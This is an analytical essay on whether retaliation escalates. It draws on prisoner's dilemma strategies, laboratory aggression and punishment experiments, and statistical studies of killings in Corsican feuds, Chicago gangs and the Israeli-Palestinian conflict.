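Each expression is a limit on how forgiving a player can be before someone can profit from it. A partner who defects once and then cooperates again gains 2 points in the first round but loses 3 in the next if the generous player punishes him, which happens with probability 1 − *q*. Defecting once therefore gains him nothing overall as long as 3 × (1 − *q*) is at least 2, so *q* can be at most 1/3. A partner who defects in every round gets 5 points when forgiven and 1 when punished, which on average is less than he would get from steady cooperation as long as *q* is below 1/2.

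Forgiveness at this rate ends a feud quickly. After Tom misreads Ana, he defects with probability 2/3, she answers a defection with one of her own with probability 2/3, and so on. The expected number of defections is 2/3 + (2/3)² + (2/3)³ + …, which adds up to 2. Each defection now provokes 2/3 of a defection on average instead of 1, so the effect of the error shrinks with every reply, as a harm does when *v*/*p* is below 1.

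Forgiveness has to be unpredictable, because a partner who can predict it can exploit it. Discover describes a rule called Tit for Two Tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. It would have won Axelrod's first tournament, but it finished 24th out of 63 in the second, where rival programs defected in every other round and so never provoked it. Such a program averages 4 points a round against Tit for Two Tats, which averages 1.5. Against generous tit-for-tat with *q* = 1/3, the same program averages exactly 3, no more than it would get by cooperating.

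The generous player still loses out from the exploiter's experiment, averaging about 2.2 points. He also has to know the payoffs. If the temptation payoff rose from 5 to 5.5, under the formula he could forgive only one defection in six. Outside a game, nobody has a table of payoffs, and a strong temptation to do harm leaves little room for generosity.

Whether generosity succeeds also depends on the other players' strategies. Nowak and Sigmund ran a simulation with 100 strategies, each with its own probabilities of cooperating after cooperation and after defection, and in each generation the more successful ones became more common. Strategies close to constant defection took over at first by exploiting the forgiving ones. When the simulation included a strategy close to tit-for-tat, even as 1% of the starting population, it survived and spread once the defectors had no one left to exploit.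 Generous tit-for-tat then replaced it, because tit-for-tat players kept punishing one another's mistakes. Without any tit-for-tat at the start, constant defection won. Strict retaliation therefore seems necessary to establish cooperation in a hostile population, although it becomes a handicap afterwards.

### Accepting a punishment one has earned

Another remedy is contrition. A contrite player who defects by accident accepts the punishment without retaliating. If Ana defects by mistake in round 3, Tom punishes her in round 4 while she cooperates. In round 5, she cooperates again despite his defection, and he copies her cooperation in round 4, so both are cooperating again. Each of them has had one round with 5 points and one with 0. Contrition can't be exploited the way forgiveness can, since Tom punishes every defection, including accidental ones.

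Axelrod (1997), in *The Complexity of Cooperation*, describes having two defence analysts play a version of the game before an audience at a US–Soviet conference in 1988. Each move had a one-in-six chance of being reversed, and the players learned of their own errors but not each other's. The American, Catherine Kelleher, defected in six of the nine rounds and scored 25, while the Soviet player, Sergei Blagovolin, defected in four and scored 15.

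Blagovolin had attributed most of Kelleher's defections to error because he expected Americans, and women in particular, to cooperate. Kelleher explained that she had expected him to think so and had defected on purpose. Axelrod calculated that if both had played contrite tit-for-tat, with the same errors, she would have scored 27, more than she earned by exploiting him, and he would have scored 22.

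In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) replayed the second tournament with random errors. Generous tit-for-tat did very well against players who had not adapted to noise. Against players who had, contrite tit-for-tat did even better, because it restored cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation. They also tested Pavlov, a rule that repeats its last move after scoring 5 or 3 and switches after scoring 1 or 0. Two Pavlov players recover from a single error in two rounds, and the rule had beaten tit-for-tat in a simulation by Nowak and Sigmund. But Wu and Axelrod found that it wasn't robust against a wider range of opponents. Against someone who always defects, it cooperates every other round and averages half a point.

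Contrition works only if the person at fault knows it. The errors Wu and Axelrod studied were moves that came out wrong, which a player can notice in his own play. When Tom misreads Ana's cooperation, he thinks she is at fault and she has done nothing wrong, so neither feels contrite. Generosity still works because it doesn't depend on who made the mistake. Perpetrators who see a harm as minor and finished are also unlikely to show contrition, since they may not recognise the other person's reply as a punishment.

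### Returning a little less

People who can adjust the size of their replies can be generous by returning somewhat less than they received, as Axelrod recommended in the 1980s. If both sides have an escalation ratio of *v*/*p* and each returns only a fraction *c* of what seems equal to them, the harm shrinks as long as *c* is below *p*/*v*. For a ratio of 1.1, each has to hold back a little over 9%. For the 38% growth of the fingertip pairs, each would have to hold back about 28%.

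One person can stop the escalation alone, but he has to compensate for the other's excess as well as his own. If each reply is 1.1 times the harm received, two replies multiply the harm by 1.21, so he has to reduce his replies by more than 17%. Molander argued that a player can add some unconditional generosity without being exploited, but too much generosity can make deliberate harm worthwhile. If Ana gained 9 by doing Tom a harm of 10, an exact reply would leave her worse off, but a reply of 8 would leave her slightly better off.

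A discount can also stop the growth without making either side feel fairly treated. Suppose Tom and Ana each hold back just enough to return exactly what they received. It then seems to each that they received 10% more harm than they sent, so both believe they are the generous one. If either decides that the other is taking advantage and stops holding back, the harm will grow again.

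## Do people escalate when they provoke each other in the laboratory?

The strangers who passed a push back and forth were told to match its force and had no reason to be angry. To study provocation, psychologists have mostly used the competitive reaction-time task, a game in which the winner of each round sets the noise or shock the loser receives. Economists use games in which players pay to cut each other's earnings and victims can pay to retaliate. The opponent in the psychologists' task is usually a computer program, whereas players in the economists' games really do harm one another, so those games are better suited to observing a spiral of retaliation.

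### One round against an opponent who isn't there

In 1967 the psychologist Stuart Taylor published the original version of the competitive reaction time test, which used electric shocks. *Examining the validity of the modified Taylor competitive reaction time test* (Ferguson and Rueda, 2009) describes how it worked. Participants thought they were playing a reaction-time game against another person. Before each round they chose the shock their opponent would receive for losing, and they knew that if they lost, they would receive the shock their opponent had chosen. In fact there was no opponent, and the experimenters had fixed the wins and losses in advance.

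Later researchers replaced the shocks with blasts of noise, which are easier to use and raise fewer ethical problems. Suppose Tom plays a modern version with 25 rounds. He sets the volume of the blast to 4 out of 10 and perhaps chooses its length. A signal appears, he presses a button as fast as he can, and the screen shows that he lost. He hears a blast at 6, which he thinks his opponent chose, and then sets the volume for the next round. Researchers treat louder and longer blasts as signs of greater aggression.

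The program would have given Tom the same loss and the same blast whether he had set his own volume to 1 or 10.

In Taylor's early experiments, participants gave stronger shocks as provocation increased, and the length of the game did not fully explain the stronger shocks. In 1975, however, Goldstein and colleagues found that aggression rose even when provocation did not, and suspected that people gradually lose their inhibitions. If so, part of any rise over the rounds is unrelated to what the opponent does.

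In 1998, Brad Bushman and Roy Baumeister, who had named the magnitude gap a year earlier, reported an experiment in which participants' settings converged with their opponent's after the first round. If the gap had inflated participants' replies, their settings should have stayed above the opponent's.

The game may make matching unusually easy, though, because in many versions players see the opponent's setting as a number. A player who sees a 6 can choose a 6 without judging how loud the noise felt, much as a clan can take one life for one life.

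### Thirteen ways to score the same game

Elson, Mohseni and colleagues (2014), in *Press CRTT to measure aggressive behavior*, found at least 13 ways of turning a participant's settings into a score. Bushman and Baumeister added together the volume and duration from only the first round, because nobody had provoked the participants yet. Other researchers averaged the volume over all the rounds, multiplied volume by the logarithm or the square root of duration, or counted how often a participant chose a volume from 8 to 10.

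The choice of measure can reverse a result. Suppose Ana and Tom each play four rounds and can set only the volume. Ana chooses 3, 5, 5 and 5, and Tom chooses 8, 2, 2 and 2. Tom's first setting is higher than Ana's, but his average is lower, at 3.5 against her 4.5.

| Score | Ana | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Volume in the first round | 3 | 8 |
| Average volume | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Number of settings from 8 to 10 | 0 | 1 |

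Tom is more aggressive than Ana by two of these scores and less aggressive by the third. None of the scores shows that Ana's blasts became louder while Tom's became quieter, which is what matters for escalation. The first-round score doesn't measure retaliation, since the participant has not yet received a blast.

Elson's team applied the published scoring methods to data from three experiments on digital games. The size and statistical significance of the effects varied greatly with the method, and the same data could give contradictory results. A researcher who tries several scores and reports whichever shows an effect can therefore find effects that aren't there. Elson and colleagues think researchers introduced most of the scoring variations in good faith, but suspect that some scores were chosen after seeing the data. They mention a study from 2000 that calculated four scores, found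 no significant difference on three, and still described a "convergence of findings".

Warburton and Bushman replied in *The competitive reaction time task* (2019) that flexibility is an advantage because researchers can adapt the task to many questions. Elson's team also accept that changing the task to answer a particular question can be useful, so the remaining disagreement is about changes made without a stated reason. Flexibility does no harm if researchers choose a scoring method before collecting data and report the result whatever it is.

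Researchers have also tried to agree on a standard method. In 2008, Ferguson and colleagues proposed a version with 25 rounds in which every participant faces the same preset sequence and sees the opponent's setting after each round. In *Toward a More Valid Assessment of Behavioral Aggression*, Lobbestael, Emmerling and colleagues offer open-source software and a scoring method derived from data.

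In *Validating a Standardized Approach to the Taylor Aggression Paradigm*, Chester and Lasko tested a standardised version of the task in two preregistered studies, with 177 and 167 people. In both, participants scored higher after being provoked. Their scores were also related to other laboratory measures of aggression and to aggressive personality traits. The evidence was mixed on whether the task predicts behaviour outside the laboratory and whether it measures aggression rather than something else.

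That something else may well be a wish to win, because the task is a competition. In *Convergent and discriminant validity of the Taylor and Buss measures* (1987), 55 men completed five tasks that measured helping, competition and aggression. The correlations between the tasks supported the view that Taylor's task measures aggression, although the sample is too small to rule out a moderate overlap with competitiveness. Critics also object that participants may choose loud blasts to deter the opponent or to return what they received, and that they have no peaceful way to respond and face no social penalty for aggression. Ferguson and Rueda warned against drawing clinical conclusions from the task.

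The finding that provoked people set louder blasts therefore holds under standard scoring. It shows retaliation but not escalation, because an average over 25 rounds can be the same whether the blasts rose, fell or stayed level.

### Why a program can't take part in a spiral

Scoring the rounds in order would not solve the problem either. Suppose the program's blasts rise from 2 to 4, 6, 8 and 10, and Ana always returns four fifths of the last blast. Her settings rise from 1.6 to 8, so she appears to be escalating, but they rise only because the program's blasts do. If two people with her habit played each other, a blast of 10 would lead to replies of 8, 6.4 and 5.1, and the quarrel would die down.

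The opposite mistake is also possible. Someone who always returns 10% more than he receives will look moderate against a program whose blasts stay near 5, because the program never raises its blasts to 6 in response to his 5.5. The escalation his habit can cause appears only when another person retaliates.

A scripted opponent is still useful for measuring how one person responds. Because the researcher controls the provocation, she can estimate how much of each blast a participant returns (*b*) and how much he adds regardless of the provocation (*a*), then calculate what two such people would do to each other. Takagi's team used a robot this way before pairing people up. But most aggression researchers have not analysed their data like this. In 2014, Elson and colleagues knew of nobody who had systematically checked how much the opponent's settings explain the variation in participants'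 settings.

Anderson, Buckley and Carnagey (2008), in *Creating Your Own Hostile Environment*, examined how an aggressive personality contributes to what they call the violence escalation cycle. Their title suggests that an aggressive player opens with a loud blast, the opponent answers loudly, and the player then has good reason to think the opponent is hostile. Dodge's research on aggressive children raised the same possibility. A programmed opponent on a fixed schedule would hide this effect, because it treats aggressive and gentle players alike. Researchers need opponents who can react, so that they can check whether the opponents of aggressive people become louder.

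### Paying to punish, and paying to punish the punisher

Economists usually let players hurt each other through money. In the standard public goods game, each of four players decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally, so each euro contributed returns 40 cents to every player, including the contributor. The group earns the most if everyone contributes, but each player earns the most by contributing nothing. Players can then pay to reduce the earnings of anyone they choose, and many punish those who gave nothing.

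Most early experiments allowed only one round of punishment. Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair (2007), in *Punishment, counterpunishment and sanction enforcement in a social dilemma experiment*, gave players several chances to reduce each other's earnings, and in some versions players could avenge a punishment. Nicklisch and Wolff (2010) observe that people behave quite differently in such sequences than when they can punish only once. They also note that many punishments fall on people who contributed generously, which gives them a real grievance.

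Nikiforakis and Engelmann (2011) studied something closer to an open-ended quarrel in *Altruistic punishment and the threat of feuds*. In their game, another punishment stage followed as long as somebody punished and could afford to continue. Players could spend everything they had earned in the current period on a single attack. In one version, they could also carry a feud into later periods.

Hardly anyone started a vendetta. About 7% of groups reached enough stages for one to be possible, and there were only 0.03 vendettas per group. A few chains stopped because a player had run out of money, but most groups avoided them by not punishing. When feuds could last several periods, players punished free riders much less, so cooperation and earnings fell progressively below those in a game where nobody could avenge a punishment. An earlier version of the paper, *Feuds in the Laboratory?* (2008),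 found no significant difference in total earnings, so the size of the loss in earnings is uncertain.

*In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) describes a longer game that the same two economists later ran with 120 students in Melbourne. Groups of four stayed together for 30 periods, and every player started each period with 20 units of money. Ten groups could not punish, ten could punish once per period without fear of revenge, and ten could punish and retaliate for as long as they could pay.

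Players contributed more than twice as much in both games with punishment (13.54 units with safe punishment and 12.63 with open-ended punishment) as in the game without it (5.17). But over the last 15 periods, average earnings were 27.69 with safe punishment, 24.34 with open-ended punishment and 22.67 with none, and only safe punishment raised earnings significantly. Some players in the open-ended game kept feuding, so the group's spending on punishment never fell, even though the threat had already produced cooperation. With ten groups in each version, the difference between the two kinds of punishment could be due to chance.

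### When vendettas became common

Fehl, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2012), in *I Dare You to Punish Me*, found far more vendettas in a similar game. They recruited 96 biology students in Germany and Austria, who played in groups of four, with new partners in each of three periods. Each period had one round of contributions followed by five rounds in which they could punish one another. In each punishment round, a player could spend up to 1 euro on punishing each of the others, in 10-cent units that each cost the target 30 cents. Everyone could see who had punished whom.

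The team counted 71 vendettas, about one per group per period, defining a vendetta as at least three punishments in a row in which A punishes B, B punishes A, and A punishes B again. They lasted an average of 3.89 of the five rounds, and 46% stopped only because there were no rounds left. Another 30% ended when a player who had not contributed to the pot gave up, and 24% when a contributor did. Players who stayed out of vendettas ended with an average of €17.05 of their initial €20, and those who took part ended with €10.44.

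The limit on each attack may explain the difference from Nikiforakis and Engelmann's game. A player who could lose everything in one reply had good reason not to start a quarrel, but one who could lose at most 3 euros to each opponent might risk it. If so, limiting the size of each attack made quarrels more frequent. The games also differed in other ways, since Fehl's groups had five rounds of punishment whatever they did.

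Whether a vendetta started usually depended on whether the first punishment was legitimate. Of the 106 cases in which a contributor punished a non-contributor in the first round, 23% led to a vendetta, compared with about half of the cases in which a non-contributor punished a contributor or both had behaved alike. People therefore accepted a loss more readily if they deserved it. This fits the finding that victims and perpetrators disagree more reliably about whether an act was appropriate than about its size.

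The players hit back harder when they had been hit harder, but their replies didn't generally grow. If A spends *x* units and B spends *y* in return, A loses *x* + 3*y* and B loses 3*x* + *y*. These losses are equal only when *y* = *x*, so exact matching means spending what the other player spent, whether the aim is to return the same harm or to equalise the damage.

Fehl and colleagues modelled the expected reply as *y* = exp(α + β*x*), with α between −1.03 and −0.61 and β between 0.15 and 0.23 depending on the round. Whichever values one combines, the typical reply is below the original:

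| Units spent on the punishment | Expected units spent on the reply |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.8 to 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.6 to 5.4 |

These figures include people who did not reply, so replies within a vendetta were probably larger, and some chains may have grown. But the escalation ratio for a typical pair was below 1, and average spending on punishment did not change significantly over the five rounds of the first period. The share of punishers who were retaliating fell from 80% in the first period to 58% in the second and 42% in the third, as players learned what vendettas cost.

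In the second and third periods, spending jumped in the last round. Players had not been told the number of rounds, but by then they could guess it. Ten people in each period caused the jump, spending an average of 85 cents in the second period and 91 cents in the third, close to the limit of 1 euro. Some were avenging a punishment from the previous round, but more were avenging earlier punishments they had left unanswered. A target who remembered only the latest punishment would have seen this as an overreaction, as in the quarrels Baumeister's team described.

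The same team also had 42 students play a version of the prisoner's dilemma in pairs, followed by five rounds of punishment. Only 12 vendettas occurred, or 0.11 per pair in each period, and they lasted 3.2 rounds on average. Seven of the 12 ended only when the rounds ran out. Fehl and colleagues think that people rely more on punishment in groups than in pairs, because in a group they can compare one member with the rest and withholding cooperation would hurt everybody. But the pairs cooperated about 80% of the time, so they had less to punish. They also could not escalate within a vendetta, because every punishment cost the target €1.50.

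### Rivals for a prize

Pairs behaved much worse when they were competing for a prize. In the experiment reported in *Vendettas* (Bolle, Tan and Zizzo, 2014), two players each started with some chance of winning a prize and could act aggressively towards each other. In two thirds of cases they ended with the worst possible outcome, even when an aggressive act brought no immediate gain. Purely self-interested players would have avoided this. Bolle and colleagues' 2010 working paper puts the figure at 60% to 80%, whether the players started with equal or unequal chances.

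Most of these pairs, then, kept retaliating until the damage was as bad as it could be. That doesn't establish that each act was larger than the one before. If two players take turns removing a tenth of the other's original chance, they match each other exactly, but both will have nothing left unless one of them stops. Retaliation with an escalation ratio of 1 is enough to ruin both sides when neither can recover what he has lost.

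Negative emotions played an important part. According to the working paper, players who vented their emotions were more likely to be aggressive, but venting also reduced aggression. Both could be true if angry players vent more than calm ones but are less aggressive than they would have been without venting.

*Pointless vendettas* (2009) studied conflict without a prize. Two groups of four met over ten identical rounds, and players could pay to reduce the earnings of anyone in the other group, without any material benefit to themselves or their own group. They did this only 13% of the time, apparently because they feared retaliation. When the experimenters added a symbolic reward, the rate rose to 40%. People may therefore attack to win even when winning is worth little, so it's hard to attribute attacks in a game with a winner to players misjudging how strongly to retaliate.

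### Separating a bad match from a wish to win or deter

A player who returns more than he received may have misjudged the two harms. He may also want to beat the other player, or to frighten him into stopping. All three explanations can produce the same settings, so researchers can't identify the cause by counting rising blasts. They could separate the explanations by changing one feature of the game at a time.

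A laboratory test of escalation would need two real people and a dial without numbers, so that neither could copy the other's setting. Some pairs would race each other for a prize, as in the usual task, while others would only take turns sending blasts of noise. In some pairs, the experimenter would pay each player for matching the loudness they had heard as closely as possible. Some players would learn just before their last move that the other person could not reply and would never meet them again.

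| Change to the game | If he misjudges the match | If he wants to win | If he wants to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for accurate matching | Excess remains | Excess shrinks | Excess shrinks |
| Remove the race and the prize | Excess remains | Excess shrinks | Excess remains |
| Allow no reply to the last move | Excess remains | Excess remains | Excess disappears |

Another group should play against a recording of someone else's moves while believing that the opponent is live. If blasts grew between real partners but not against the recordings, the growth would come from how two people respond to each other. Players could also rate every blast they sent and received on the same scale, which would show whether those with the largest magnitude gap also retaliate too strongly.

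Experiments have already tried parts of this design. The pushes between Shergill's pairs grew, but the noise blasts between couples did not. Fehl's ten late punishers come closest to a test of deterrence. They spent most on punishment when they expected no further round and would never meet their targets again, so they can't have been trying to change anyone's behaviour towards them. They also don't seem to have been trying to match the harm they received and misjudging it, since many had waited several rounds until nobody could hit back.

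## Do counts of killings show feuds and wars escalating?

In a laboratory game, the experimenter knows who punished whom, when and by how much. For feuds and wars, the closest equivalent is a list of deaths, because people report killings to the authorities more often than threats or beatings. If the list gives the date of each death and the killer's and victim's sides, a researcher can use it to look for escalating retaliation.

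Suppose each killing provokes the other side to commit *r* killings on average, counting unavenged killings as zero. As with the escalation ratio, the killings multiply if *r* is above 1. If *r* is below 1, the retaliation dies out, and the first killing leads to *r*/(1 − *r*) more in total.

| Killings provoked by each killing (*r*) | Later killings expected from one |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
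| 0.8 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 19 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

If the two sides retaliate at different rates, the product of the rates decides whether the deaths grow, as with any other harm.

Killing can persist without escalating. Suppose that ten new quarrels a year each begin with a killing, and that *r* is 0.5. About 20 people will die every year for as long as new quarrels keep starting at this rate. Both sides avenge some of their dead and the yearly toll doesn't fall, even though each quarrel eventually ends.

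### Corsica and other feuding societies

*Feuding, Patronage and the Courts in Nineteenth-Century Corsica* (Wilson, 2019) counts at least 65 distinct feuds on the island during the century. Between 1826 and 1831, crimes against the person were nine times as common in Corsica as in the rest of France. Around 1890, its homicide rate was still four or five times that of the Seine, the department with the next highest rate. Sixty-five feuds in a century is less than one a year, which seems few for such a violent place. Either most killings did not start a feud or many feuds left no trace in the records.

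Roger Gould's finding that revenge was rare points to the first explanation. His research covered 1850 to 1890, according to a grant summary on Grantome. In *Collective Violence and Group Solidarity*, Gould argues that sociologists overestimate how often groups fight because they assume that hostility between groups is enough to make their members take part. An avenger risks his life but shares the honour with his whole family, so each cousin has a reason to leave the revenge to another. If most Corsican killings went unavenged, *r* was well below 1.

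Court documents may be least complete for the quarrels most likely to continue, though, because a family that planned to avenge a death had good reason not to help the court. The courts may also have ended some feuds by imprisoning a killer before the victim's family could take revenge.

Cross-cultural comparisons, such as Ericksen and Horton's 1992 study of kin vengeance, can show how widely custom allows relatives to avenge a death, but not how many deaths followed each one. *Segmentary Lineage Organization* (2022) comes closer because it compares actual conflicts. In a segmentary lineage society, people belong to nested branches of kin and are expected to side with closer relatives against more distant ones, so a quarrel between two men can draw in two families and then two clans. The study compared places on either side of ethnic boundaries, which tend to be alike in other respects. The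 segmentary lineage societies had more conflicts, and the difference was clearest for conflicts that were retaliatory, long or large.

This is the best evidence in this research that some social arrangements make retaliation grow. However, a conflict can grow because more people join it, even if nobody returns more harm than their side received. Researchers also had little other evidence on large conflicts to compare it with. *Culture of honor* notes that earlier research on norms of revenge covered assaults and homicides and provided no direct evidence about civil wars.

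### Gang killings in Chicago

The most detailed counts come from American street gangs. In *Murder by Structure*, Papachristos (2009) used police records to draw a network of Chicago's gangs, with an arrow from the killer's gang to the victim's for each killing. Of the city's 931 homicides in 1994, 284 involved a gang member as killer or victim. In 36 pairs of gangs, each gang had killed someone from the other.

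Some of those pairs would arise by chance, because a gang that kills many people will probably kill someone from a gang that has killed one of its own. To allow for this, Papachristos ran 5,000 simulations in which every gang committed and suffered as many killings as it really had, but which gang killed which was random. The simulations averaged about 15 such pairs. Gangs therefore tended to kill members of the gangs that had killed theirs, though the simulations did not account for some pairs having more to fight over than others.

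For 1996 and 1997, Papachristos checked whether the victim's gang killed someone from the killer's gang within six months. This happened after 45% of the 466 killings that involved a gang member. If every killing had a 45% chance of provoking exactly one in return, one killing would lead to about 0.8 more in total. Papachristos writes that a single murder soon generates a dozen more as violence spreads between gangs, but that would require each killing to provoke about 0.92 others on average.

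Papachristos's 45% isn't quite *r*, because it leaves out second and third acts of revenge for the same death, and attacks on other gangs, which would make the true figure higher. But he couldn't tell whether a gang committed the later killing because of the earlier one. Two gangs that kill each other's members every few months over territory would seem to avenge every death.

Another comparison in the same study also suggests that gangs committed fewer than one killing in return for each one they suffered. In 1994, gangs that had suffered one more killing than others had also committed about 0.8 more on average. Since this compares totals for a whole year, it can't show which killings came first.

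The rivalries lasted longer than most people stay in a gang. Papachristos compared the networks of gang killings in 1994, 1998 and 2002 and found correlations of 0.53 between the first two, 0.56 between the last two and 0.44 between the first and last. Very few people are likely to have taken part in killings eight years apart. New members inherited their gang's enemies, much as heirs inherited blood feuds.

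But over the same years, Chicago's overall homicide rate fell by a third, from 33.4 to 22.3 per 100,000 people. Gang killings made up about 35% of homicides in an average year, so gangs kept fighting many of the same enemies while the city became less deadly. However, killings among Hispanic gangs in 2002 no longer resembled those of earlier years, after the Latin Kings, who had been at the centre of most of the earlier killings, became less prominent. Papachristos thinks police action against the Latin Kings may be one reason.

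He also spent 15 months with two street workers who mediated gang disputes. Members told him that if they didn't retaliate, every gang that heard about it would think they were weak and attack them. Of the 20 turf disputes he observed, only two were about money. A gang that kills for its reputation isn't necessarily trying to match its loss, and can restore its standing by attacking a weaker gang that had nothing to do with that loss.

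In the summer of 2003, a gang leader known as Slick left prison and called for a truce among the gangs of his alliance, the Almighty Vice Lord Nation. Other leaders thought he was trying to take control. The war that followed included several shootings and at least two killings. It subsided only after an attempt on Slick's life left him paralysed. Neither side had evened the score, but his rivals no longer had to worry about him taking over.

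Papachristos, Hureau and Braga (2013) later studied 244 gang killings in Chicago in 2008 and 2009, and 207 shootings, fatal and non-fatal, in Boston in 2009. In both cities, most gangs were in violent conflict with only one other gang. The team estimated how different circumstances affected the odds that one Chicago gang would kill a member of another:

| Circumstance | Approximate effect on the odds |
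|---|---|
| The two gangs' territories touched | 10 times as high |
| The gang had killed someone from the other in 2005 or 2006 | 2.4 times as high |
| The other gang had killed one of its members in 2008 or 2009 | 1.5 times as high |

In Chicago, a shared border predicted killing much better than a recent death did, while in Boston past conflict mattered more than a shared border. Gang retaliation is usually short-lived, so the team left a year's gap between the old killings and the new ones. They therefore think the old killings guided gangs towards familiar enemies more than they prompted direct revenge. Members stay in a gang for less than three and a half years on average.

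The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *The Diffusion of Lethal and Nonlethal Violence in Gang Networks* likewise describes a gang's past conflicts as one of the best predictors of whom it will fight next. In a project funded in 2021, Papachristos asked why violence returns to the same streets for decades while others a few blocks away stay peaceful. If the way a city was built keeps causing quarrels in the same places, killings could persist there even with very little revenge.

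### Israelis and Palestinians

For wars, economists have tried to detect retaliation in daily death counts. In *The Cycle of Violence*, Jaeger and Paserman (2008) asked whether deaths on one side of the Second Intifada, a Palestinian uprising, helped predict later deaths on the other. They used deaths between September 2000 and January 2005.

Let *P*ₜ be the number of Palestinians killed on day *t*, and *S*ₜ the number of Israelis killed. In its simplest form, the model for Palestinian deaths is

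*P*ₜ = *c* + (*a*₁*P*ₜ₋₁ + *a*₂*P*ₜ₋₂ + …) + (*b*₁*S*ₜ₋₁ + *b*₂*S*ₜ₋₂ + …) + error

The *a* terms allow for violence that continues from one day to the next whatever the other side does. If the *b* terms still improve the prediction, economists say that Israeli deaths "Granger-cause" Palestinian deaths, which they take as a sign that Israel retaliates. A second equation with the two sides swapped tests whether Palestinians retaliate.

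Jaeger and Paserman found that Israeli deaths predicted later Palestinian deaths, but Palestinian deaths did not predict later Israeli ones. They concluded that the two sides were not in a predictable tit-for-tat. They got the same result whether they used the number of deaths or only whether anyone had died, and reported that it did not depend on how many past days the model included. Other economists dispute the last claim, arguing that the one-way result depends on how the model accounts for past days and that both sides were retaliating.

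In *Israel, the Palestinian Factions, and the Cycle of Violence*, Jaeger and Paserman separated Israeli deaths by the Palestinian group that claimed them. Palestinian deaths rose after killings claimed by groups linked to Fatah, the ruling party, but not after killings claimed by Hamas, Palestinian Islamic Jihad or other factions. Jaeger and Paserman suspect this is because the factions took different positions on negotiating a two-state solution. If so, Israel's response depended on who had done the killing as well as on how many people had died.

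*Both sides retaliate in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict* (Haushofer, Biletzki and Kanwisher, 2010) reached the conclusion in its title using vector autoregression, a similar method that estimates the equations for both sides together. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, the data ran from 2000 to 2008 and covered 4,874 Palestinian and 1,062 Israeli deaths. The data also included rocket attacks, air strikes and the destruction of homes.

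Rockets may account for much of the disagreement. A militant group can fire one soon after an Israeli attack, but most lethal retaliation takes longer to prepare and may fail. If Palestinians often tried to retaliate but only a few attempts succeeded, Israeli deaths would come at irregular times, and a model based only on deaths would show no response. In their VoxEU column, Jaeger and Paserman listed non-lethal violence among the factors they had not yet examined.

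Golan and Rosenblatt (2011) criticised the 2010 paper in *Revisiting the statistical analysis of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict*. According to Haushofer, Biletzki and Kanwisher (2011), in *Reply to Golan et al*, Golan and Rosenblatt suggested that the data might be nonstationary, meaning that their distribution may change over time. This matters because if both sides kill many people in one year and few in another, deaths on one side will predict deaths on the other even if nobody retaliates.

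Haushofer and colleagues replied that they had allowed for such changes by including a separate term for each year. They used calendar years instead of political events to avoid having to choose which events mattered. Using calendar years does keep researchers from picking the breaks that suit them, but a two-month offensive would still raise deaths on both sides above the average for its year.

Even if both sides retaliate, the number of deaths may not be growing. These tests check whether the *b* terms differ from zero, but escalation depends on how large they are. Suppose each Israeli death led to two more Palestinian deaths and each Palestinian death led to 0.2 more Israeli deaths. Both responses could be statistically significant, but each full round of retaliation would be only 0.4 times the size of the last.

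The total number killed on each side can't show whether a conflict is escalating. Between 2000 and 2008, about 4.6 Palestinians were killed for every Israeli. If 4.6 were Israel's escalation ratio, the Palestinians' would be about 0.22, and the product of two ratios calculated this way is always 1, whether or not the violence is growing.

The ratio also depends on which harms one counts. Excluding casualties in Gaza, *Occupation, displacement, and violence in the West Bank* counted 1,092 Palestinian and 198 Israeli deaths in records from 2014 to 2024, or 5.5 Palestinians for every Israeli. For injuries, the ratio is about 17, with 68,220 Palestinians and 3,920 Israelis hurt. These later figures show how unequal the losses were, but the study didn't test whether either side's attacks followed the other's.

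Haushofer and colleagues suggest that cognitive biases may lead each side to underestimate how much of the other's violence is retaliation, and so to underestimate its own part in prolonging the conflict. This is close to the magnitude gap, but counts of deaths and rockets don't measure what either side perceived, so testing the suggestion would take surveys or experiments. Daily counts can't establish blame either. Discover's *Israel and Palestine are Both Fighting Back* points out that the Allies spent the second half of the Second World War attacking, but were still fighting a defensive war because the Axis was responsible for it.

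### Deaths that are missing or hard to connect

Incomplete records tend to understate retaliation. Suppose gangs avenge 60% of killings, but the police identify the gangs involved in only half of all cases. Among killings where the police identified the gangs, the records will show only 30% as avenged, because the police will identify the gangs in only half of the revenge killings. The 2013 gang study used only cases in which the police had identified both the killer and the victim as gang members, so it probably missed some retaliation.

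Researchers also can't count the killings that somebody prevented. The street workers in Chicago carried messages between gangs, talked members into putting down their guns and sometimes physically stood between them. A low rate of retaliation in a city with such mediators doesn't show that its gangs would stop retaliating on their own. If the mediators lost their jobs, *r* might rise above 1 even though nobody became more vengeful.

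Outside events can make two sides look as if they are retaliating when they are not. If peace talks collapse on a Monday, militants may attack on Tuesday, and the army may carry out a raid on Friday that it planned because the talks failed. Tuesday's deaths would then help predict Friday's without having caused them. Adding past deaths to the model would not solve this, because the failed talks caused both attacks. Researchers would have to record the talks too, or find something that raised violence by one side and could not have directly affected the other.

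It can be even harder to decide which death a killer was avenging. In a civil war, an avenger who can't reach the person responsible may kill someone else instead. *Blood Revenge in Civil War* argues that the possible targets can widen to include anyone in the culprit's military, ethnic or religious group. Someone comparing two families' losses would miss such a killing, and someone comparing two armies' losses might count it as an ordinary act of war.

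The victims of retaliation may not belong to the side that gave offence, and the offence may not have been violent. *Verbal attacks on terrorist groups increase violence against civilians* traced how governments and the armed group ISIS responded to each other. Governments reacted to ISIS atrocities, as expected. But ISIS reacted most strongly to verbal attacks, mainly by attacking civilians. These attacks were most severe two days after the verbal attack and continued for another two weeks. A list of deaths would omit the verbal attack, so the first of these killings would look unprovoked. If a researcher included the verbal attack, the killings would look like extreme escalation, although there is no common scale for comparing a speech with a massacre.

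### How often the killing grows

In the counts from Corsica and Chicago, retaliation usually stops early. Revenge was rare in the Corsican court records, and more than half of the Chicago killings in 1996 and 1997 were not followed by a killing in return within six months. A smaller number of pairs of groups keep killing each other's members for years, at a rate that can hold steady or fall. Sustained escalation is the hardest pattern to find, though segmentary lineage societies come closest to showing it. The Israeli–Palestinian studies leave the question open because they show that both sides retaliate, but not how much.

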